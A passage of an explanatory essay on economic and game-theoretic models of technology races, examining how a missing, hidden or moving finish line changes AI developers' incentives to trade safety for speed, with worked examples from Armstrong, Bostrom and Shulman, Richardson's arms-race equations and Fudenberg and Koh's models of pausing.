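# How races without a clear finish line change incentives to cut safety corners

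## How race models connect the finish line to safety

A technology race is a competition in which firms, states or laboratories each try to be the first to reach a technical achievement. Economists have modelled these races since the 1970s, at first as patent races, which end when one competitor makes a discovery, at a random date, and takes the patent. The achievement that ends a race is its finish line, and the payoff that goes only to the winner is the prize. Most modellers assume that both exist. This assumption matters little when the technology is harmless, but when it is dangerous to build, a competitor who is behind can often gain ground by cutting corners, which means accepting a higher chance of disaster in exchange for faster progress. How much a competitor gains by doing this depends on the prize and on whether anyone can tell where the finish line is.

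### The trade between speed and safety

Precautions slow development because they use the same staff, money and machines as the work itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures this trade-off in computing power. Chips used for safety research cannot be used to build stronger systems, and at full speed the laboratories in his model put half of their computing into stronger systems and 5 percent into safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, count development steps instead. A careful developer in their game spends extra on precautions at every step and needs W steps to finish. A careless one skips the precautions and needs only W/s steps, where s is the resulting gain in speed. At s = 1.5, a task of 100 steps shrinks to about 67.

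Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described much the same trade-off. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies should also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention "has time to keep up". Two months later, ABC News reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

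Some people doubt that the trade-off between speed and safety is this simple. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents the other side's argument that researchers may need to study powerful systems before they can learn to control them, so slower progress at the frontier would also slow safety research. (The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) If this were the only way speed affected safety, slowing down would improve safety very little. The models that follow assume instead that, at the margin, a competitor can gain speed only by giving up some safety, and vice versa.

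### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The AI literature usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. It models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its machine first and wins. The machine then works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

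A working machine is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival's machine works, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model, explains that at e = 0.4 a team considers a rival's success 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

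Now let there be two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap D (Armstrong and colleagues write it Δ). Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the follower has to make up the gap by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Winning would then be worth about s − D to it, since a winner's expected payoff equals its safety level. If the follower stays behind, the leader's machine works with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

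s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is also its chance of collecting the prize. But if s is above D/e, the follower undercuts it and the leader loses. The leader therefore sets s at D/e, or at 1 if D/e exceeds 1. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no competitor gains by changing its own alone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the follower's safety. When the leader's safety is below the ceiling of 1, the follower's is (1 − e)D/e. This equals the leader's level minus D, so the two scores are equal and the follower is always about to overtake. The follower never builds anything in this equilibrium, but its threat to do so holds down the leader's safety.

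With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would overtake. With e = 1, the leader's maximum drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The same lead allows complete safety only when e is 0.2 or lower.

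A race's overall risk is the average over every gap that chance might produce. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula puts the chance of disaster at about 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Halving enmity lowers the two-team figure to about 42 percent.

In their best-known result, two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5 (again with μ = 1 and e = 1). The risk is then one in two, lower than when everyone knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team can be ignorant of its own capability because AI developers know their resources well enough but do not know how hard AI is, or which routes lead there. This is about as close as their paper comes to a finish line at an unknown distance, but all the teams still agree on what the finish line is, and one of them crosses it first.

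### What the result rests on

The arithmetic needs one prize, one moment that settles who gets it, and teams that agree about both.

Enmity measures how much worse it is to lose than to win, so narrowing that difference has the same effect as lowering e. Bova and colleagues use this to study a windfall clause, a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms pledge half and regard money going to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2, even though the firms are no friendlier or more capable than before.

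Han and colleagues vary the prize in another way. Their competitors earn a benefit b at each step and a final prize B at step W. They ran computer simulations in which players copy more successful strategies, with B = 10,000, b = 4 and a 60 percent risk of a setback for players who always skip precautions. Careless players took over when W was small, and careful players took over when W was so large that the prize per step was less than b. In short races where skipping precautions made players 1.5 times as fast, everyone did better if all were careful once the risk exceeded one third, but the careless strategy still spread until the risk reached about 78 percent. In the basic version of this game a setback hits only the careless player, so it leaves out the shared catastrophe central to the Armstrong model. The results do suggest that how strongly a finish line encourages competitors to skip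 precautions depends on how near it is and on what they earn along the way.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the single moment of winning matters because the highest score is certain to win, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make winning a matter of probability, with a parameter called decisiveness that sets how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer has a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and over 99 percent if it is 50. At the upper extreme, their model reproduces D/e. When decisiveness is near zero, luck decides the race, so sacrificing safety barely improves the chance of winning and both sides choose full safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the same effect by dividing the advantage a racer gains from skimping on safety by the degree of technological uncertainty.

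The need for teams to agree on the goal is easier to miss, because no symbol stands for it. A gap of 0.2 makes sense only if both teams measure themselves on the same scale. The follower can work out whether undercutting the leader on safety is worthwhile only if it knows the leader's goal and shares it. When two competitors pursue different goals, D has no obvious meaning, and neither does the level of safety that a lead is supposed to allow.

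### Ways a finish line can be unclear

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that the race metaphor implies a finish line and that competition over AI has none. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the US government for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Both object to the word "race", but the lack of a finish line is only one possible problem with it.

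- Nobody knows where the line is. In 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons.
- Rivals cannot see anyone cross the line. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and put it into storage without a public test.
- The line does not exist, and payoffs flow for as long as the competition lasts. Countries compare their economic output year after year, but "there is no GDP race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark.
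- The line moves after each milestone. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States launched its own a few months later, and the two went on to compete for the Moon.
- Competitors disagree about what the line is. One country may sprint for AGI while its rival works to spread existing AI through its economy, and Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count these as two of at least five separate US-China races.

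The term "hidden line" covers both a line at an unknown distance and a line whose crossing nobody can observe. Different parts of the model still apply in each case. A team that does not know the distance can still compare scores with its rival, but it cannot tell whether its lead will last long enough to count. A team that cannot see the crossing may keep cutting corners for a prize that someone else has already taken. An endless race has no finish line, and each competitor earns a flow payoff, which is an amount per unit of time that depends on its own position and its rival's. Because such a race has no final score and no winner to whom D/e could apply, models of endless races have to start from different premises.

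People often dispute which description fits a given case. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with the space race, which had its "flag-on-the-Moon moment". But no one had settled on the Moon as the finish when the first satellite went up, and a finish line that looks obvious in retrospect may not have been obvious to the competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and the only candidate they can find for AI is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. Whether AI could ever provide such a lead is an open question, and they doubt it. Arbel and Tokson think it unlikely, since knowledge leaks to competitors and further effort tends to bring diminishing returns, though they grant that a machine far beyond human ability might bring enormous strategic advantages. Believing that such a lead is possible may be enough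 to change conduct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that the fear of a rival turning a technological lead into a decisive advantage might push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

### A finish line is not a danger threshold

A danger threshold is the level of a technology beyond which disaster becomes possible or certain. It is easy to confuse with a finish line because the two coincide in the Armstrong model, where the winner completes its machine and the machine either works or causes a disaster. Other models separate the danger threshold from the finish line.

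*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with a danger threshold and no finish line. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge improves independently at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard (the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not yet happened), which can grow with the excess. The firms earn continuous profits rather than a prize for winning. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, until a disaster ends the profits of both. If a firm exceeds the safe level and then stops, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up, which takes two years if the excess is one unit and safety knowledge advances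 by half a unit a year.

Gan's model has a finish line, and the hazard accumulates before laboratories reach it. In his main scenario, which he presents as an illustration and not an estimate, laboratories at full speed take 18 months to get from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every domain. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Gan assumes that the danger then stops, because a very capable system still under control could help make its successors safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that several of the catastrophic risks could materialise long after the first AGI. If they are right, everyone, including the winner, would still be at risk after the race is won.

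The two kinds of line also give competitors opposite incentives. Seeing a prize gives a competitor a reason to reach it first, while seeing where disaster begins gives that competitor, and everyone else the disaster would ruin, a reason to stop short of it. A race may have either line without the other, and competitors may know exactly where one is but have to guess at the other. Knowing that a race has no clear finish line therefore doesn't tell us how well the competitors can see the danger.

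### Four views of the incentive

One view is that an endless race keeps safety permanently too low, because a competitor who slows down always loses ground and no finish ever relieves the pressure. A second view is that an endless race instead lets rivals hold back as long as the others do, because there is no final prize to win and they have future profits to protect. A third view is that the race has a decisive finish line but competitors can't see it, so they choose their precautions according to how close they believe it is. A fourth view is that rivals are running different races, so each one's willingness to cut corners depends on what it thinks winning means.

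## The case that an endless race keeps safety permanently short

In a race with a finish line, a firm can put off three months of safety testing and plan to do it after winning, when no rival can take the prize away. An endless race has no such moment. Suppose that falling three months behind costs a firm 5 percent of its income for as long as it stays behind. Catching up on testing would cost the firm that same 5 percent whether it did so this year or next. So if the testing isn't worth the cost now, it won't be worth it later either, unless the profits or the danger change.

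Skipped safety work also tends to pile up, because each new system builds on earlier ones that nobody finished testing. A firm that wanted to fix everything would need a longer pause every year, while its rival kept moving. This requires only that income depend on relative position and that each firm expect the other to use any pause to get ahead, so it can happen without reckless firms or an enormous prize.

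### Richardson's arms-race equations

One of the oldest models of a competition without a prize comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and later tried to describe arms races mathematically. In *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960 after his death, two countries spend x and y a year on arms, and their spending changes over time as follows:

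dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms g and h represent grievances that would make each country arm even against a defenceless rival. The equations include no prize and no point at which the competition ends.

Spending stabilizes if ab is greater than kl and grows without limit if kl is greater than ab. To see why, suppose the second country permanently adds one unit of arms. The first country eventually responds by adding k/a units, and the second responds to those by adding (l/b)(k/a) units. Each round of reactions is smaller than the last if that product is below 1, and larger if it is above 1.

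In a stable case with k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, each country starts from zero, spends 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three, and gradually approaches 10. If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at 5, so the rivalry permanently doubles their spending even though the race is stable. If k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, with g and h unchanged, each country spends 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and only something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy or war, can stop the growth.

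Richardson was writing about arms, but his stable case also reasonably describes two laboratories that fund speed from their safety budgets. Their precautions fall to a lower level and stay there, without any sprint or crisis. In the runaway case, the laboratories keep cutting precautions until none are left.

The same equations can also produce disarmament. With the same runaway values but goodwill in place of grievances (g = h = −10), two countries that each start at 11 reach 30 after three years, while two that each start at 9 disarm completely in a little over two years. A competition without a finish line can therefore escalate or end in disarmament, depending on where it starts and how the competitors feel about each other.

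Richardson fitted his equations to the combined military spending of the two European alliances before 1914 and found runaway growth, although he had only a handful of annual figures. He described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model react without considering whether reacting serves their interests, which a firm deciding whether to skip a safety test presumably would consider.

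### Why a lead may not relieve the pressure

Economists have studied endless races between firms that think ahead. An early example is Reiko Aoki's *R&D Competition for Product Innovation: An Endless Race* (1991). Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) summarises a model Aoki presented in 1988, in which the competition lasts for an infinite number of periods. A firm earns monopoly profits, duopoly profits or nothing. A follower whose technology falls too far behind the leader's earns nothing until it gets close enough again, but it hasn't lost the race.

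Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studies two firms that innovate repeatedly. The state of the competition is the gap between the number of innovations each has introduced. Effort makes it more likely, but not certain, that the gap will move in a firm's favour. Hörner works out the equilibria in which each firm's effort depends only on the current gap.

Hörner shows that two competing firms do not necessarily work hardest when they are level. A firm invests when it is sufficiently far ahead, because it may then be able to secure a lasting lead. It also invests when it is behind, partly to regain the lead and partly to keep its rival from getting out of reach.

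In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a leader with a large enough gap can take full precautions and still win. A lead can also end a patent race early. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) gives conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can preempt its rivals, provided they cannot leapfrog it. In Hörner's model, a leader may instead push harder because its lead is comfortable. If the extra effort comes from cutting precautions, neither the leader nor the follower reaches a point where it can relax. This conclusion about safety is an inference, because Hörner's model includes no safety choice and no disaster.

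Hörner's result also gives a reason to doubt that the pressure lasts forever. Even without a finish line, competition can subside once one competitor has a durable lead, because a rival that can no longer hope to catch up has little reason to keep spending. According to Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, small changes in the parameters determine whether theory predicts sustained competition or an entrenched leader with less research overall. Most of their laboratory races tended towards the entrenched leader.

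### A race that ends only when the firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the most developed model of this view, and it adds the disaster that Richardson and Hörner leave out. In it, two firms each advance at a constant speed until they decide to stop, and a firm's technology level is the time it has spent racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible, because a firm that has broken up its teams and infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again.

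Each firm earns a flow of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm that stops advancing keeps earning, but its profit falls if its rival continues. While either firm is still advancing, both face a risk of disaster that depends only on the more advanced technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both firms stop, because in this model only developing the technology is dangerous.

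A firm deciding whether to go a little further has to compare the proportional rate at which progress raises its future profits with the hazard rate of losing them all. If its rival's technology stayed where it was, the firm should continue only as long as the proportional gain exceeds the hazard.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking one unit of time as a year, a firm's technology raises the value of its product by 30 percent a year. The firm also gains market share by pulling ahead, which adds another 50 percent a year when the two firms are level, for a total gain of 80 percent, or 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at 40 percent a year. After two years it has reached 0.45, still well below 0.8, so a firm that assumes its rival will stay where it is keeps going. The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years.

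If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, 3.5 years is also the furthest the technology can advance in any equilibrium. Suppose both firms are still racing at that point and one stops. The other firm's rival is no longer advancing, and the hazard now matches the gain from continuing, so it stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so neither has to fear that its rival will race on alone. The same reasoning works with more than two firms.

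Fudenberg and Koh also derive a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. In the example, this is about 1.9 years. In any equilibrium, the leading technology ends up between the floor and the ceiling. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. They can't stop together any earlier, because each would prefer to continue alone for a while after the other stopped. The August 2026 version of the paper adds that the ceiling is the only outcome exactly when a firm gains more from both stopping there than from stopping first at any earlier date.

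This is evidence against the claim that firms in an endless race never stop racing. The model has no finish line and the firms care only about their own profits, yet they stop, though late. In the example, the chance that disaster has already happened is 78 percent by the 3.5-year ceiling and 44 percent by the floor. If the firms always split the market evenly, so that neither could gain share by pulling ahead, both would stop after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Rivalry over position accounts for most of the difference.

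The firms stop even this late only because the danger grows faster than the reward. If the hazard stayed at 0.25 a year, it would always be below the 30 percent a year that a firm gains from a better product alone. Neither firm would ever stop, even with perfect information about the other, and disaster would be certain eventually. Firms in the model count a disaster only as the loss of their own future profits. A government that counted the harm to everyone else would want them to stop sooner.

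### When a rival learns too late

Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with two remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. One possible reason, based on the paper's model, is that a firm may not know for some time whether its rival has stopped.

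Suppose a firm detects that its rival has stopped only after a random monitoring lag. Until the rival finds out, a firm that stops first loses income as the rival pulls ahead, and the hazard continues because the rival is still advancing. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing on. Racing forever is then an equilibrium in which each firm continues because the other does, and disaster is certain. There are other equilibria in which both firms stop, but neither firm can bring one about by stopping alone.

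To find out how long the lag must be, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler case in which the hazard is constant and already exceeds the gain from further progress, so both firms would like to stop together immediately. Write G for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, E for the rate at which its rival's progress erodes them, λ for the hazard and r for the rate at which the firm discounts future income. Racing forever is self-enforcing if the average lag is longer than

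(λ − G + E)/(rG).

With G = 0.5, E = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, this comes to 15 years. If both firms stop at once, each can expect future income worth ten years of its current profit. Racing forever is worth only 1.2 years of profit, because disaster will probably come soon. Stopping first with an average lag of one year is worth 4.7 years, so a firm in that position would gain a lot by stopping alone.

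These numbers weaken the view considerably. Most competitors could presumably discover within 15 years that a rival had shut down its research. A lower hazard shortens the critical lag, but it is five years even when λ is barely above G. The formula also implies, against intuition, that a stop is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous or a rival's progress hurts more. Both make staying in an endless race less attractive, whereas a firm that stops first suffers from them only until its rival notices.

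Shorter lags don't remove the problem completely, because each firm would still rather be the second to stop. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race ends in every equilibrium if detection is fast enough and the hazard and the losses from falling behind stay within certain limits. On average, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount of roughly the same order as the average lag.

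### Doubts about the rival

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A firm that stops first now faces a rival that may be slow to notice and may not respond even when it does. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two years, this probability falls into three ranges with different outcomes.

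| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 percent | They never stop, and disaster is certain |
| About 9 to 17 percent | They may all stop at once, or all race forever |
| Above about 17 percent | They cannot be certain to race forever, and the chance that they do shrinks as trust grows |

In the middle zone, a firm is willing to stop at an agreed moment but not to go first. Two pairs of firms with the same technology and beliefs could therefore end up differently, one pair safe and the other racing towards disaster. In the top zone, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. If each firm gives the other an even chance of being rational, two firms that are both rational have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever. If one firm is not rational, the other's decision to stop does not end the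 danger.

The threshold is only 9 percent because the hazard in this example is extreme. Racing for a single year carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, so a mutual stop is worth a large risk. Lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.6, with everything else unchanged, puts the boundary of the bottom zone at about 38 percent and eliminates the middle zone. Mistrust does more damage when the technology is somewhat less dangerous, because a firm has less to gain from trusting its rival.

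Faster detection can also make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that believes its rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational (odds of 0.09). If the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 years, both firms can agree to stop together. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium only when the lag falls below about seven months.

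Quick confirmation that a rival has stopped makes it less risky to cheat on a joint stop. A firm can keep racing past the agreed day and stop only once it has that confirmation. If confirmation takes years, waiting is dangerous for the firm as well, and it does better to stop on time. If confirmation takes only a year, waiting is tempting, and when each firm expects the other to wait, the agreement collapses. Even faster confirmation eventually helps, because a firm that stops first can count on a rational rival to follow quickly. Below a chance of about 5 percent, no speed of confirmation is enough to sustain the agreement.

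On this view, the lack of a finish line matters less than what the competitors know and believe about each other. Inspections that shortened the lag from three years to one would help more trusting rivals but could destroy an agreement between very suspicious ones.

### Danger that remains after the race

The results above assume that the hazard vanishes as soon as both firms stop. This assumption favors restraint by leaving out the unrepaired work that the argument began with. A firm that stops building new systems may still be in danger if it keeps running one that it never tested properly.

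In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard stays forever at the highest level the firms reach. Stopping then keeps the hazard from growing but doesn't remove it. A firm compares its proportional gain in profit with λ′/(r + λ) instead of the hazard λ itself, where λ′ is the rate at which further progress raises the hazard. The denominator includes λ because a firm already facing a lasting hazard has less to lose by adding to it. In the earlier example, the hazard grows at 40 percent a year, so this ratio can never exceed 0.4. The gain for two firms that are level is 0.8, so the ratio never reaches it and the 3.5-year ceiling disappears.

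That variant is the best support for the view because it shows how skipping safety work can weaken the reason to stop. But stopping is permanent in it, so a firm can't pause to repair its systems and then return to the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can slow down and speed up again, so each can make its restraint depend on what the other does.

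## The case that an endless race makes restraint possible

A firm that expects to earn money from a technology for decades will lose that income if the technology causes a disaster. A competitor chasing a single prize has much less to protect. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Cutting corners would raise that chance to 50 percent but add a 20 percent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. The firm's expected payoff rises from 10 to 40, so it cuts corners. Now suppose the firm instead earns 10 a year indefinitely, an income worth about 100 today. Cutting corners would raise this income by a tenth, with the same 20 percent risk of losing it all. The expected payoff falls from 100 to 88, so the firm takes precautions. Cutting corners would have to raise its income by more than a quarter to be worth the risk.

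Banking provides some evidence for this. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) studied banks between 1986 and 1994. It found that those with high franchise value, meaning the present value of expected future profits, held more capital and took less portfolio risk. Prudence may also make a bank more valuable, which could explain part of the correlation.

Competition can remove this motive for caution. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, show in a theoretical model that competition can undermine prudent banking, because a bank with lower future profits has less reason to avoid gambling. *Competition, Stability and Efficiency in Financial Markets* argues that competition squeezes banks' margins and pushes them towards riskier borrowers. An endless race therefore encourages restraint only if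 the competitors expect it to stay profitable.

### What a last round does to cooperation

Even a firm with a lot to lose may cut corners if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose two laboratories decide each year whether to take precautions. If both do, each earns 3 a year. A laboratory that skips them earns 2 more and reduces its rival's earnings by 4, through lost customers and shared accidents. So if both cut corners, each earns 1, and if only one does, it earns 5 and the careful one loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both are careful than if both cut corners.

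Suppose both laboratories know that the competition will end after ten years. In the tenth year, cutting corners can't reduce their later earnings, so both do it. They know this in the ninth year, so being careful that year gains them nothing, and they cut corners then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so each laboratory earns 10 over the decade instead of 30.

Cooperation between laboratories could unravel even if they didn't know exactly when the race would end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes an argument, apparently first made by Kavka in 1983, that cooperation unravels whenever both players know some upper limit on the number of rounds. The entry adds that, in practice, people in long games of known length cooperate about as much as people in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. One explanation, which Kreps and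 colleagues worked out in 1982, is that a rational player may cooperate for most of a game if it believes its opponent might simply respond in kind.

If the competition has no last round, each laboratory can promise to be careful for as long as the other is and to cut corners forever after a breach. Write δ for the value today of one dollar received a year from now. Being careful forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Being careful is at least as good when

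δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the payoff from cheating alone minus the payoff when both laboratories cheat. If the laboratories value next year's dollar at 90 cents, being careful is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

The more a player can gain by breaking cooperation, the more it must value future payoffs for cooperation to last. Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), describes a game in which one player can take 100 instead of 10, after which the other ensures that both get nothing forever. Cooperation then requires that a dollar next year be worth at least 90 cents today. A large final prize has a similar effect, since a single successful breach could win it.

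The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the chance of the game continuing affects the calculation in the same way as patience. If the two laboratories value next year's dollar at 90 cents, they can stay careful as long as the chance of the competition ending in any given year is no more than about 44 percent. But if both know that this chance will rise above 44 percent in 2035 and stay there, they will cut corners from 2035, and the same backward reasoning will lead them to cut corners now. Restraint doesn't require the race to be endless, but it does require that neither competitor can foresee a time when the end will be imminent.

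The threat also has to be credible, because carrying it out may hurt the punisher too. Aumann explains that players who are patient enough can still cooperate if punishment lasts only until the breach has become unprofitable and any player who fails to punish is punished next. In the laboratory example the threat is credible without this arrangement, because a laboratory gains nothing from being careful once its rival has stopped being careful. For the same reason, cutting corners forever is an equilibrium however patient the laboratories are, so restraint is only one possible outcome of an open-ended game.

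A more serious difficulty is that every round of the game above starts from the same position, while in a technology race a gain made this year may carry over as a lead next year. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, by Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), presents a model of conflict in which waste increases as the players value the future more. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) reaches a similar result for disputes in which fighting changes the rivals' later strength, and its laboratory subjects also chose to risk conflict more often as the future became more important. Patience can therefore favour racing if a lead lasts, so a fair test of the case for restraint needs a model in which leads last.

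### A race alongside a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when one of two firms pulls ahead, it keeps its lead unless the other catches up. Both firms face a hazard only while the leader's capability exceeds the safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle. Each firm can raise its capability at any speed from 0 to 1, and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

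A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns a flow profit of

exp(αA − βB).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β until a disaster ends it. If both pace, staying exactly at the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no danger.

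With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 to each firm's profit growth. It also exposes each firm to a hazard, assumed here to be a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms therefore prefer to pace if λ is above 0.5.

But if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down to the safe speed would reduce its profit growth by (1 − g)α = 1. The term β drops out because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit either way. Slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard greater than 1.

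These two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and a strategy of always racing is not.

If one unit of time is a decade, the cutoffs are about 5 and 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the firms discount future income at 30 percent a year, so that pacing together is worth four years of current profit. At a hazard of 3 percent a year, racing together is worth 4.3 years, so both firms prefer it despite a 26 percent chance of disaster in the first decade. Just below the lower cutoff, they would still race, even though that chance rises to 39 percent. Better communication would not help, because neither firm wants to slow down.

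Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace themselves now give up much less growth. The discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff when the hazard is constant, but it does when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because the worst danger then comes later and impatient firms give it less weight. If that hazard starts from zero, Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

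### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can make this happen by slowing down alone. At a hazard of 7.5 percent a year, pacing together is worth 4.0 years of current profit and racing together is worth 3.6. If the firms start level at the threshold and only one slows down, the other crosses it anyway. The slower firm still faces the same danger and falls further and further behind, so it gets only 2.7 years of profit.

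A leader has more influence because nobody is above the threshold until it crosses. If the leader is at the threshold and its lead equals one year of full-speed work, it can advance at the safe speed for two years before its rival catches up. If both then pace themselves, slowing down is worth 3.7 years of the leader's current profit, slightly more than the 3.6 it would get by racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth only 3.5 years. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with a growing hazard, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 percent. Both losses are small, but a profit-maximizing leader would keep racing to avoid them.

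Much as in the laboratory game, the threat of future racing can sustain restraint. Both firms pace, but if either stops pacing, both race forever. The threat is credible when the hazard is between the cutoffs, because racing is then itself an equilibrium. It works as long as each firm would always rather have both pace than have both race.

Restraint also depends on where the firms start, because a pause above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up. In the example, tied firms that have passed the threshold by more than about five months of full-speed work would rather keep racing than pause for the roughly ten months safety would need to catch up. Firms that would pace themselves from a safer starting point may therefore keep racing if they start too far above the threshold.

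### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop a system internally and release it only after a fixed lag. Until its release, rivals can't observe the system, and it earns no profits and causes no danger. A firm that secretly races during a monitoring lag of L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it can't eliminate the lead.

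With the same numbers as before, the longest lag that permits pacing depends strongly on the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of racing together, in years of current profit (pacing is worth 4.0) | Longest lag at which both can pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 4.3 | None |
| 6 percent | 3.8 | 0.9 years |
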